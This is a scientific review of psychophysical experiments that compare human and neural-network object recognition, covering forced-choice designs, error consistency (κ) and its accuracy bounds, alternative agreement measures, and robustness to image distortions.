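# Psychophysical tests of whether AI vision models share human perceptual concepts

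## Running the same perceptual experiment on people and on networks

Psychophysics is the experimental study of how responses depend on the physical properties of a stimulus. An experimenter shows someone an image, varies one property (such as its contrast or the amount of noise laid over it), and records the answer. Since the late 2010s, vision scientists have run the same experiments on artificial neural networks that recognise objects in photographs. Below, "observer" means a person or model responding to the images.

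Comparing networks with people became interesting because the networks became accurate. AlexNet, which won the main image-recognition contest in 2012, learned from 1.2 million photographs in the ImageNet collection. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) reports that AlexNet got 16.4% of new photographs wrong when sorting them into 1,000 classes, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's winner. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the top five. According to *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022), 29 of the 38 competing teams had passed 95% accuracy when the contest ended in 2017, which is as good as people or better.

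Two observers can label ordinary photographs equally well and still mean different things by the labels. Suppose one identifies an animal by its outline and the other by its fur or skin. Ordinary cats have both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so both observers will label them correctly, however many photographs they see. If they are shown a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, the first will call it a cat and the second an elephant.

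"Concept" is a loaded word in philosophy. A thin notion is enough here, made up of things that behaviour can test. Two observers share a concept to the extent that they agree on:

1. Which items fall under it. Observers who share "chair" should call the same images chairs and go wrong on the same images. The test is a forced choice, a task in which the observer must pick one answer from a fixed list, with the answers compared image by image. Controversial images make it harsher: experimenters generate them so that two models classify them differently, and people then judge who is right.
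2. Which cues decide it. Experimenters set cues against each other in cue-conflict images, which have the shape of one category and the texture of another. Or they remove one cue at a time and measure how far accuracy falls.
3. Which changes leave it unaffected. A chair is still a chair upside down or in fog. Experimenters apply distortions (controlled degradations such as noise, blur or reduced contrast), turn the object round, or add tiny perturbations computed to change a network's answer. They also work backwards, by generating model metamers: images that a model represents almost identically to a natural image at a chosen stage of processing. If people cannot recognise the metamer, the model is indifferent to changes that matter to people.
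4. How it relates to other concepts. In an odd-one-out task the observer gets three items and picks the one least like the other two. Enough of these choices show whether "dog" lies nearer to "wolf" or to "sofa".

Agreement on one of these does not guarantee agreement on the rest. For example, Wichmann and Geirhos note that networks trained to withstand tiny perturbations do particularly badly on rotated or low-contrast images.

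### One trial, on both sides

Much of the work on object recognition uses a single design from the University of Tübingen, with small variations. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) ran a recent version in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. Participants see a small square for 300 milliseconds to fix their gaze, then the image for 200 ms, then 200 ms of pink noise, a kind of visual static in which coarse patterns are stronger than fine ones. They then click on one of 16 everyday categories, such as airplane, knife and oven, whose names appear in a four-by-four grid. This version adds a "not clear" button for images they can't make out. Older versions showed icons instead of names, which Burgert and colleagues suspect encouraged people to choose by shape.

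The Tübingen experiments typically involve four to ten observers, who each judge between 160 and 1,280 images. They first practise on undistorted images, with a beep for each mistake, and guess when they are unsure.

The network gets the same image, usually 224 by 224 pixels, but an ImageNet network has no output for "dog". It has outputs for over a hundred breeds of dog. Asking people to use all 1,000 classes would be hopeless, since most people can't name the breeds, so experimenters bring the network down to the 16 categories instead. They use WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words from general to specific, to find which ImageNet classes belong under each category. The 16 categories take in 227 of the 1,000 classes. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, then average the network's probabilities within each category:

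score(category) = (1/n) × (sum of the probabilities of its n classes)

The category with the highest score is the network's answer.

Averaging the probabilities of the fine classes in a category can give a different answer from adding them. Suppose that "dog" pools 100 classes and "chair" pools four, and that a network puts a total probability of 0.50 on the dogs and 0.10 on the chairs. Adding gives "dog", but averaging gives "chair", with 0.025 against 0.005 for dog. If every fine class is equally common in training, a category with 100 classes has 25 times the prior probability of a category with four. A participant choosing among 16 buttons has no such reason to expect dogs. Averaging removes this advantage and ranks the categories as the network would if all 16 were equally likely beforehand.

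Burgert and colleagues instead add the probabilities and count an answer as correct only if the total exceeds 0.5, though taking the largest total gave them nearly the same results. Another option is to retrain the network's last layer on the 16 categories. The Tübingen group avoids this because retraining introduces further choices, and because in one small network the last layer contains more than half of all the adjustable parameters, so retraining it arguably means testing a new network.

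### Why so fast, and what stays unequal

A 200 ms presentation lasts about one fixation, the pause between two eye movements. Wichmann and Geirhos explain that this timing is meant to isolate "core" object recognition, the fast and apparently effortless sorting of things into cats, cars and houses. With more time, a person can look around the image and reason about it. The noise mask is meant to cut short the feedback from later to earlier stages of the visual system "as much as psychophysically possible", and the pressure to answer quickly prevents deliberation. Most of the networks in these comparisons run in one pass from pixels to answer, so the procedure tries to limit people to something like one pass too.

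Attempts to run the same experiment on people and networks succeed only in part. A network has the whole image at uniform resolution throughout the computation, while human vision is sharp and coloured at the centre of gaze and blurry and nearly colour-blind towards the edge. Experience differs even more. AlexNet learned from labelled still photographs, while people learn from a moving world that they can walk around in, and they are not blank slates at birth. However, some networks have now trained on billions of images. When a person and a network disagree, researchers cannot tell from the trial alone whether the cause is how the network is built or what it learned from.

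The format of the answer also differs, since a network ranks all of its labels while a participant chooses only one. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, imagines two people looking at Michelangelo's *David*, one of whom says "man" and the other "marble". Nobody would conclude that their visual systems differ, especially if each would have given the other's word as a second choice.

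### The kinds of model

The oldest type of model in these comparisons is the convolutional network (CNN), which applies filters at every position of the image. AlexNet and ResNet-50, a common reference model, are both CNNs. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and uses attention, a mechanism that lets every patch influence every other. ViTs have been displacing CNNs since 2020. When trained on labelled photographs, either type produces the class probabilities described above.

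A contrastive image-text encoder learns from images paired with their captions instead. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million such pairs. These encoders output vectors (lists of numbers) rather than text. To run a forced-choice test, experimenters compute one vector for the image and one for each category name, then take the name with the closest vector as the answer. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text, so a written prompt replaces the buttons that human participants press. A visual reward model takes images or video of an agent's behaviour and scores whether the agent met its goal.

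### What matching answers can prove

Geirhos and colleagues caution that people and a network can make the same errors on the same trials while using different strategies. Quicksort and Mergesort, for example, are different sorting algorithms that always return the same list, so nobody could tell them apart by their output. Similar errors are therefore necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy, and if a person and a network fail on different images, that is evidence against a shared strategy.

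Geirhos and colleagues propose error consistency (κ), which measures how far two observers are right and wrong on the same images, beyond the overlap expected from their accuracies alone. On plain ImageNet photographs, both people and networks were right about 96% of the time, which leaves few errors to compare. This is one reason the field uses so many silhouettes, line drawings and images such as cats with elephant-skin texture.

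The gap between "necessary" and "sufficient" matters less for shared concepts than for shared strategies. Two observers who agreed on every possible image would share the concept in the four-part sense above, however each of them processed the images. But every experiment uses a finite set of images. Agreement on those images supports a guess about the others, and the guess is more reliable if the experimenter chose the images to try to make the observers disagree.

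Firestone questions the other half of the inference, that disagreement shows two observers differ. He borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that objects fall. Yet when psychologists show them a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air, they stare longer than at an object at rest, as if surprised. They know about gravity but have poor motor control. The distinction can also help confirm a difference. A chimpanzee's failure to speak English might be due to its vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but no grammar, which makes a real difference in competence more likely.

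Firestone draws three rules for what he calls species-fair comparison, and the cases behind them are more persuasive than the slogan.

- Limit machines like humans. Some of the perturbations that change a network's answer are too small to alter a single bit on an ordinary 8-bit display. A participant who fails to notice them is looking at a screen on which they do not exist.
- Limit humans like machines. CNNs confidently label certain patterns of noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People call the same patterns meaningless. But when Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the networks' own labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
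- Align the task to the observer. People can recognise an object from a small crop of a photograph until the crop reaches a critical size, and then their accuracy collapses. Networks declined gradually on the same crops, which looked like a basic difference in how recognition works. However, the experimenters had chosen the crops by testing people. When Funke and colleagues chose crops by testing networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed in the same way.

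One difference between people and networks remained after all this. In an experiment that Firestone describes, Kim and colleagues trained nine CNNs to classify two abstract shapes as the same or different. All nine performed at or near chance on a task that people find trivial, and neither eyesight nor labels could explain the gap. Firestone considers the difference deep. Wichmann and Geirhos give a reason for caution: successful training proves that a task is possible, but a failure shows only that a particular network, with its data and training procedure, did not learn it. By that reasoning, the nine failures do not show that CNNs in general cannot do the task.

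Firestone's argument can also be too lenient. He notes that CNNs that relied more on texture than on shape came to rely more on shape after researchers retrained them on images where texture was no help, and he concludes that the networks could have used shape all along. The retraining shows something about what such networks can learn, but it doesn't give the original network a concept based on shape, so anyone who uses that network still gets a concept based more on texture.

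A related mistake is to score nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of human competence, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". Firestone's example is a small child, who has a human brain but would probably score poorly on a test of how brain-like its behaviour is. The remedy is to run people on the same trials and compare the agreement between people and a model with the agreement between one person and another, known as the human–human ceiling. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation (2024)* applies the distinction between performance and competence to language models, where a badly worded question can hide a model's ability much as clumsy hands can hide a baby's.

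### The argument over benchmarks

Bowers and colleagues think that much of the field has collected the wrong kind of evidence. In what they call a prediction-based experiment, researchers take a large and varied set of images, measure how well a network predicts the responses of people or monkeys, and report one score. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one property of the images and compare the conditions to test a hypothesis. Bowers and colleagues mainly criticise Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they predict brain recordings and behaviour. Some of its data came from an experiment with 17 image manipulations, including a comparison of photographs with line drawings, which tests the role of shape. Brain-Score averaged the results across the manipulations, which removed the comparisons needed to test such hypotheses.

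Their deeper objection is that one thing can predict another without working like it, as a digital clock perfectly predicts the reading of a mechanical one. They also cite an experiment in which Malhotra and colleagues added pixels to photographs so that the position of the pixels gave away the category. Networks learned to classify by the pixels and ignored the photographs. Dujmović and colleagues then compared a network of this kind with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques, checking whether the same pairs of images were similar in both. For some placements of the pixels, the network matched the recordings as well as networks trained on natural photographs did, even though it told cars from fruit by a patch of pixels and so did not share the monkeys' concept of fruit.

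From this and a long list of experiments, Bowers and colleagues conclude that current networks explain almost no findings from psychology. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published their article in 2023 together with replies. In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023), several of whom work on Brain-Score, object that the critics offer no better model and that psychology's hand-made stimuli cover almost none of the space of possible images. They propose turning the critics' favourite experiments into benchmarks. On the one benchmark they had finished, which concerns shape perception, some networks already matched the human data as closely as the noise in those data allows. They also rightly point out that two of the cited studies tested networks without collecting any human data.

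Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis…*, call the choice between benchmarks and controlled experiments a false dichotomy. Neural networks in general can implement any computation, so an experiment can refute a particular network but not neural networks as a class. Researchers learn from each refutation what to repair.

Other replies disagree about whether networks are becoming more like human vision. In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, Linsley and Serre (2023) report that the mismatch with human strategies is getting worse as networks grow larger and more accurate. In *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) expect that today's limitations will often be overcome. Both views can be true of different measures, since a network's classifications can become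 more like people's while its internal activity becomes a worse predictor of brain recordings.

In their response, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) deny that they advised abandoning neural networks. But they reject the demand that a model of vision accept real photographs as input, calling this ability "a perk, not a barrier to entry". Some older psychological models handle only line drawings but account for human sensitivity to how the parts of an object fit together.

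That last dispute is about how to explain human vision, and it doesn't affect whether a particular network shares people's concepts, since the networks in question all take photographs as input. The complaint about averaging is relevant to that question, because a single score may hide that a network matches people on colour changes but fails on outlines. A benchmark can still be a controlled experiment, as DiCarlo and colleagues say, provided that it reports each condition separately.

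Wichmann and Geirhos reviewed the behavioural evidence in the same year and called networks "promising—but not yet adequate" models of core object recognition. They regard networks as the best predictors of object recognition so far, but poor explanations of it. To show the remaining gap, they propose a thought experiment with two sets of images. The first contains images with tiny adversarial perturbations and slightly unusual viewpoints, on which networks could drop to 0% correct while people hardly notice the changes. The second contains distorted images on which people consistently fail and networks excel. They argue that nobody could assemble both sets if people and networks recognised objects in the same way. This argument is slightly too strong, because picking images after the fact will separate any two observers who are not identical, including two people. It depends on people failing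 as a group on images that networks recognise well.

They also insist that any such verdict applies only to the models tested, and that researchers often test old ones. At the 2022 meeting of the Vision Sciences Society, 13 abstracts mentioned AlexNet, which was by then ten years old and long outdated, and five mentioned a transformer.

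## Error consistency: do two observers fail on the same images?

If two observers each name 95% of images correctly and their mistakes are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of the images. Such agreement shows little more than that both are accurate, so error consistency (κ) corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

Jacob Cohen published κ in 1960 as a measure of how well two raters agree, and it is still common in medicine and the social sciences. In 1964 David Green argued that psychophysics should predict responses to individual stimuli and not only averages, an approach he called "molecular psychophysics". Geirhos and colleagues combined κ with Green's approach in 2020 to compare people with CNNs.

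### From counts to κ

To compute κ, an experimenter only needs to know which images each observer got right. It makes no difference how many categories there were, or which wrong answer anyone gave. If p1 and p2 are the two accuracies, then:

observed = (images both got right + images both got wrong) / (all images)

expected = p1p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The first term of the expected agreement is the chance that both observers are right if their errors are independent, and the second is the chance that both are wrong. The numerator of κ is the observed agreement minus the expected agreement, and the denominator is the largest value that difference could take. Observers whose errors are independent score 0. Observers who succeed and fail on exactly the same images score 1, and a negative score means that each tends to succeed where the other fails.

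Suppose a person and a model each judge 160 images, with these results:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 76 | 44 | 120 |
| Person wrong | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 88 | 72 | 160 |

The two observers are both right on 76 images and both wrong on 28, so they agree on 104 of 160, an observed agreement of 0.65. Their accuracies are 0.75 and 0.55, which gives an expected agreement of 0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.525. So κ = (0.65 − 0.525) / (1 − 0.525) = 0.125 / 0.475, or about 0.26. Independent observers with the same accuracies would be expected to both be right on 66 images and both be wrong on 18, so this pair agreed on 20 more images than expected by chance.

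*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) gives an equivalent form that is easier to interpret. κ is twice the covariance between the model's success on an image and the share of people who succeed on it, divided by (1 − expected). So κ is high when the images that are hard for people are also hard for the model.

### Unequal accuracy caps the score

The person in the example got 32 more images right than the model did, so on at least 32 images one was right and the other wrong. Observed agreement therefore cannot exceed 1 − |p1 − p2|, which here is 0.80, and κ cannot exceed 0.275 / 0.475, or about 0.58. This pair's κ of 0.26 is almost half of that maximum, though only about a quarter of the value for perfect consistency, which is 1.

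Geirhos and colleagues derived this bound themselves and warned that κ "corrects for accuracy but is not independent from it". Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, give a version that needs only the difference in accuracy, d:

κ ≤ (1 − d)² / (1 + d²)

If the accuracies differ by 0.2, κ is at most 0.62. If they differ by 0.6, it is at most 0.12.

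Because of this cap, a low κ from a model that hardly ever fails is no evidence that it sees differently from people. Suppose a model gets every image right and a person gets 75% right. They agree on 75% of the images, the expected agreement is also 75%, and κ is exactly 0. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that this result doesn't depend on the person's accuracy, although κ is undefined if both observers are perfect, because the formula then divides zero by zero. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) similarly points out that a model's κ with people has to approach 0 as its accuracy approaches 100%.

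### The first results, from 16 CNNs

Geirhos and colleagues took their images and human answers from earlier Tübingen experiments. Ten people had judged 1,280 cue-conflict images, 160 line drawings that an edge detector had extracted from photographs, and 160 black silhouettes. Two other people had judged ordinary ImageNet photographs. On the cue-conflict images, an answer counted as correct if it named the shape.

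The experimenters tested 16 standard CNNs, from AlexNet to the 152-layer ResNet-152, all trained on ImageNet. They also tested CORnet-S, a recurrent network, which passes its activity through the same stages repeatedly. Its developers had designed it to resemble the pathway in the primate brain that recognises objects, and called it the current best model of that pathway based on its Brain-Score results.

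On cue-conflict images, the average κ between two people was .331. The average between a network and a person was .068 for ResNet-50, .066 for CORnet-S and .080 for AlexNet, which was then eight years old. CORnet-S's highest score with any person was below the lowest score between two people, yet CORnet-S and ResNet-50 scored .711 with each other. The highest score between any two CNNs was .793, for DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which come from different families and have 121 and 18 layers.

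Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not generally make more human-like errors. Their κ with humans was higher on silhouettes, lower on ordinary photographs, and no different on cue-conflict images or line drawings. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and CNNs very likely use different strategies, and that adding recurrence doesn't necessarily change how a network behaves.

How much of this is due to accuracy? They published the accuracy of every observer, so the bound above gives the highest κ that ResNet-50 could have reached with a typical participant:

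| Images | People's mean accuracy | ResNet-50's accuracy | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Line drawings | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Silhouettes | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

ResNet-50's κ of 0.068 on cue-conflict images is more than half of the maximum its accuracy allowed. Two people with accuracies of 0.76 and 0.84 could have reached 0.75. On line drawings the network was bound to score close to zero, because it got only one drawing in seven right. The difference between people and CNNs on these two sets is real, but accuracy alone already shows most of it. Silhouettes are the fairest of the three tests because κ had room to vary, and the better networks also came closer to people on them.

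The same caution applies to a smaller result in the paper. Among networks with different amounts of training on restyled images, κ with people rose from .068 for a network with a 21% shape bias to .195 for one with an 81% shape bias. This fits the idea that networks that rely on shape make more humanlike errors. But naming the shape was also the correct answer, so the second network's accuracy was probably closer to people's too, which raises the maximum possible κ.

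### κ as a share of copied answers

Klein and colleagues found a more intuitive way to interpret κ. In their model, one observer copies the other's result (right or wrong) on some share of the images, p_copy, and is right or wrong independently on the rest. If the two have the same accuracy, κ equals p_copy, so a κ of 0.3 means that they behave as if one copied the other's result on 30% of the images.

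If their accuracies differ, κ equals p_copy multiplied by a mismatch factor:

f = (1 − p1² − (1 − p1)²) / (1 − expected)

Here p1 is the accuracy of the observer whose results are copied. In the worked example, with the person as the source, f = 0.375 / 0.475, or about 0.79, and p_copy is one third. A model that copied the person on a third of the images and got 45% of the others right would, on average, produce the counts in the table. If the person copied from the model instead, a share of about one quarter would produce the same counts.

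If people are right on exactly half of the images, the factor f is 1 for every model, however accurate, and κ can be read directly as a share of copied results. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend making the images hard enough that people get about half of them wrong. In practice, however, they advise aiming for an accuracy of about 75%, and never above 90%. This is usual in psychophysics because participants who fail half the time lose motivation. At 75%, f varies with the model's accuracy, so researchers who follow this advice should still report f, or at least both accuracies.

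### Error bars

κ depends on individual images, and a typical experiment with people doesn't have many of them. To find out how far chance could have moved the result, Klein and colleagues use bootstrapping. From an experiment with 160 images, they draw 160 at random, allowing repeats, and recompute κ. They do this thousands of times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the values. For the person and model in the worked example, this range runs from roughly 0.12 to 0.40. That is wide enough to cover both a barely noticeable resemblance and the kind of agreement that two people show.

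The range narrows slowly as images are added. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, it was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials. It is wider when observers are almost always right or almost always wrong. Small experiments also underestimate κ in those cases, because some of the random draws contain no errors by one of the observers, and each of those draws contributes a zero, as described above. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer. The 2020 experiments with line drawings and silhouettes had 160 each.

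### Why the gap survives and the rankings don't

Klein and colleagues then returned to the best-known application of κ, a 2021 benchmark in which 52 networks and small groups of people classified distorted images. The benchmark averages κ over the participants in each condition, then the levels of each distortion, then all 17 distortions. Klein and colleagues bootstrapped the whole calculation to get error bars for the final score.

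People were still clearly more consistent with each other than any network was with people, but each network's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. Across the bootstrap samples, the average rank correlation with the original order (Kendall's τ) was 0.88, which means that about 94% of pairs of networks kept their order. The benchmark can therefore distinguish a network near the top from one near the bottom, but it can't show which of two neighbours is more like people.

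The gap holds up because it is large, at roughly 0.2. The interval for a single experiment of 400 trials is about that wide, so one such experiment could easily have missed the gap, but averaging over many conditions narrows the interval considerably. Neighbouring networks differ by far less than 0.2, and even the averaged data are too noisy to separate them.

Brain-Score uses the same human data and has the same problem. It doesn't store the networks' answers to individual images, so Klein and colleagues used the copy model to generate answers with the right κ and plausible accuracies. A vision transformer trained with CLIP's method came first, but any of the other networks in the top ten could have been second. This criticism is narrower than the one Bowers and colleagues make of Brain-Score, but it is harder to dispute, because even someone who accepts the benchmark's purpose should draw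 few conclusions from its ranking.

Bootstrapping doesn't correct for unequal accuracy, however, and more data would shorten the error bars without raising the cap on κ. In many conditions of the 2021 benchmark, the networks' accuracy was so far from people's that κ could only be small. People are closer to one another in accuracy, so κ would tend to be higher between two people than between a person and a network, even if the networks had found the same images hard. Klein and colleagues considered dropping the mismatched conditions but kept them, because otherwise each network would face a different set of tests. The gap is statistically reliable, but its size exaggerates how much people and networks differ over which images are hard.

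The human–human ceiling is an average over people who differ a lot. For the ten people who judged the silhouettes, Athreya and Malladi calculate a mean κ of 0.489 on half of the images, but single pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. A model can also beat the average. Each person makes some mistakes that others don't, so a model that failed only where most people fail would agree with each of them better than they agree with each other. By August 2026, four closed VLMs had reached the ceiling on these silhouettes, so the low scores of 2020 do not hold for machine vision in general.

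### Same image, different mistake

Suppose a person sees a blurred bear and says "dog". One model also says "dog" and another says "oven". κ counts both models as agreeing with the person on this image, because all three answers are wrong. The difference between the two models' answers surely matters when testing whether a model shares the concept of a bear.

Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, compare the situation to an exam. If two students fail the same question, it may just have been hard. If they keep choosing the same wrong options, they probably share a misunderstanding. Their first measure, misclassification agreement, uses only the images that both observers got wrong:

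misclassification agreement = (share with the same wrong answer − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

The share of agreement expected by chance depends on how often each observer gives each answer on the images both got wrong. In the worked example, there were 28 images that both observers got wrong. If they gave the same wrong answer on 14 of these, and chance alone would produce 10% agreement, the score is (0.50 − 0.10) / 0.90, or about 0.44. This score is based on only 28 images, though, and more accurate observers will have fewer shared errors to compare.

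Their second measure, class-level error divergence, does not require both observers to see the same images. For each true category, it turns each observer's wrong answers into a distribution (for bears, perhaps 60% dog, 30% cat and 10% something else). It then computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and increases as they become less alike. The final score is the sum of these divergences, each weighted by the number of errors in its category. Researchers can therefore compare a new model with an old experiment even if only a table of confusions survives. However, the weights are raw counts, so the score also grows with the number of errors, and scores from experiments of different sizes are not directly comparable.

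An earlier paper, *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021), separated these two kinds of information. Its simpler measure, which recorded only how errors were spread over the true categories, correlated strongly with κ. A second measure, which also recorded which wrong answers were given, did not correlate with κ.

Xu, Bikakis and colleagues found a similar independence between κ and misclassification agreement when they computed both for people and networks on distorted images. Many pairs of observers scored high on one measure and low on the other. High κ with low misclassification agreement occurred mostly on heavily distorted images, where both observers were nearly always wrong. The opposite pattern occurred mostly on easy images, which produce few joint errors. The researchers advise against relying on either measure alone. Overall, pairs of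 networks were the most alike, followed by pairs of people, then pairs of one person and one network.

Difficulty affects all of these scores, so it makes sense to hold it constant. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, sorted 65 distortion conditions by how far each one lowered people's accuracy. They averaged κ and misclassification agreement for each model and divided the result by the human–human value for the same condition. CNNs made more human-like errors than vision transformers when the images were moderately hard for people, but the order reversed when the images were very hard. A benchmark that pools easy and hard conditions would miss this reversal. CLIP and other models trained on images with text did well at both levels, although none of the models approached the human–human ceiling.

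At very low contrast, people agreed closely on which images they could recognise, but hardly at all on what the images they couldn't recognise looked like. On images so degraded that people were only guessing, both kinds of agreement nearly vanished. A model's low score on such images is therefore uninformative, and the 2026 analysis leaves them out.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) adapted κ to language models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their version counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the models' output probabilities. They find that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

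### Comparing what comes before the answer

All the measures so far are based on the observer's final answer, which depends both on how much an image looks like a clock to the observer and on how readily the observer says "clock". Qian, Geisler and Wei argue that κ mixes these two factors and that this distorted the 2020 results.

The set has 160 line drawings in 16 equal categories. Two networks that called every drawing a clock would be right on the same ten and wrong on the same 150, so their κ would be 1 although neither had recognised anything. The real networks were less extreme, but Qian and colleagues found that they heavily favoured some categories on the line drawings. They trace this to averaging probabilities within each category. When they replaced the averaging with a classifier trained on each network's second-to-last layer, accuracy rose, the favouritism shrank, and κ between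 networks fell considerably. So the finding that CNNs resemble each other more than people resemble each other was at least partly due to how the experimenters read out the networks' answers. Qian and colleagues also attribute part of the low κ between people and networks to unequal accuracy, as the table of caps above would suggest.

It isn't obvious that the new classifier is the fairer choice, because it was trained on the line drawings and the original network was not. The better choice also depends on the research question. Removing a preference for answering "clock" makes sense if the goal is to explain vision. But if the goal is to test whether a network's concept of a clock matches people's, its tendency to label everything a clock is relevant evidence.

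The alternative that Qian and colleagues propose is decision variable correlation. It compares the evidence that an observer has for one category over another, before that evidence becomes an answer. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take two categories, such as cars and chairs, and record the observer's internal activity for each image. For a network this is the second-to-last layer, and for an animal it is the firing of neurons.
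2. Compress the activity to 25 dimensions and find the direction that best separates the two categories.
3. Measure how far along that direction each image lies. This is the decision variable, and a car near the midpoint is one that could almost pass for a chair.
4. Correlate the decision variables of two observers over the images of one category, correct for noise in the recordings, and average over all categories and pairs.

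Two observers score high if the same cars look most chair-like to both. Neither accuracy nor a preference for one answer enters directly.

They applied this to recordings of 100 neurons in each of two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images of objects in eight categories. The correlation was about 0.57 between the two monkeys, but averaged only 0.29 between a monkey and a network, across 43 networks trained on ImageNet. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy scored lower. Neither training on much larger datasets nor training to resist tiny perturbations helped. Pairs of networks were about as similar to each other as the two monkeys were.

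The gap between brains and networks therefore remains after controlling for accuracy and answer preferences, but it is smaller. The networks reached about half of the monkey–monkey value here, compared with about a fifth of the human–human value on the 2020 cue-conflict images. Qian and colleagues also computed κ on the monkey data, using the same type of classifier to read out "decisions" from brains and networks. They got 0.22 between the monkeys and 0.13 between monkeys and networks. So κ agrees closely with the new measure when the observers are similarly accurate and the experimenters read out their answers in the same way.

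Two monkeys are a very small sample, although a third animal from another dataset showed the same decline with ImageNet accuracy. Some of the 0.29 correlation may also be trivial, because even the images' raw pixels correlated with the monkeys' decision variables at 0.15 and 0.20. The monkeys only looked at the images and did not name them, and chairs and cars may not matter to them as they do to people. To run the comparison on people without recording from their brains, researchers would have to infer the decision variable from their choices, and the existing method for that works only with two possible answers.

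## Recognition of distorted images

Experimenters usually degrade photographs to produce enough errors to compare. They pick one distortion, such as noise or blur, and increase it in steps from none to a level at which nobody can name the object. At every step, people and models sort the images into the same 16 categories. Each observer's accuracy, plotted against the strength of the distortion, starts high and falls towards 6.25%, the score for guessing among 16 categories.

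If a model's curve falls before people's does, the model probably relies more on something that the distortion removes. Blur, for example, removes fine detail such as fur but keeps the coarse layout of light and dark, so a model that fails on blurred cats while people still recognise them was probably using the fur. A high-pass filter removes the coarse layout and leaves mainly thin edges. If a model still recognises images when people no longer can, it may be using something that they ignore or can't see. Xu and colleagues interpret the curves in this way. But a model can also do better than people because its training images contained the same distortion, and the curve alone doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

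### Three networks and twelve distortions

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme et al., 2018) compared people with three CNNs trained on ImageNet (ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet). It used twelve distortions and collected 82,880 answers from people in the laboratory, usually five or six people per distortion. The networks did about as well as people on greyscale images and images with altered colours, and slightly worse at low contrast. They did much worse with blur, high-pass filtering, rotation, uniform noise (which changes the brightness of each pixel by a random amount) and eidolon distortions (which scramble an image's local structure).

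As the images got harder to recognise, people kept using all 16 answers about equally often, but the networks' answers became concentrated in a few categories. ResNet-152 classified almost every very noisy image as a bottle. Under phase noise, which disturbs how the patterns in an image line up, it answered "dog" and "bird" most often. This bias may have arisen partly because the experimenters still added up the probabilities of the fine classes in 2018 instead of averaging them. However, class frequencies did not fully explain the bias, which also varied with the type of distortion.

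The experimenters then trained new networks, all variants of ResNet-50, on distorted images. Each network trained on a single distortion beat people on that distortion by a large margin, so the design could cope with noise. But the skill didn't carry over to other distortions, and a network trained on uniform noise was close to chance on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and vice versa. Training on eight distortions at once didn't help much. Networks trained this way got only 11–14% right on the type of noise left out of their training, while a network trained on that noise got more than 70%.

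Geirhos and colleagues point out that people who have never seen a shower of confetti can still recognise objects through it. Nobody can train a network on every possible distortion, so they regarded the failure to generalise as a basic problem. The comparison with people is slightly incomplete, because the experimenters never formally tested people on salt-and-pepper noise. They relied instead on the fact that the two kinds of noise look much alike.

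### What larger training sets changed

The 2018 experiments showed different images to different people, so nobody could compute error consistency from them. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) repeated the twelve distortions with the same images for everyone. It added five sets of images whose whole style was changed: sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images, and photographs restyled as paintings. The resulting benchmark, which Klein and colleagues later bootstrapped, covers 17 manipulations and 52 models. It contains 85,120 answers from 90 people, and the models' training sets ranged from one million to about one billion images.

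The best models now matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the 17 image sets. The size of the training set made the biggest difference. Standard CNNs trained on 14 million to 940 million images did far better than those trained on ImageNet. The best vision transformer, trained on 14 million images, beat people on average. Learning without labels, which many researchers had expected to make networks more human-like, hardly helped. One family of such models, SimCLR, handled noise and low contrast well, but so did networks trained with labels and the same cropping, colour changes and blur.

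However, Noisy Student, a CNN trained on 300 million images, was much more accurate than people overall but had poor error consistency with them. CLIP, trained on a similar number of images, had much better error consistency, so the number of images can't fully explain the difference. To test whether CLIP had simply learned from better labels, the researchers used it to relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet images and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels. This did not make the network more robust. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's method also did badly. CLIP's advantage seems to depend on combining that method with a transformer.

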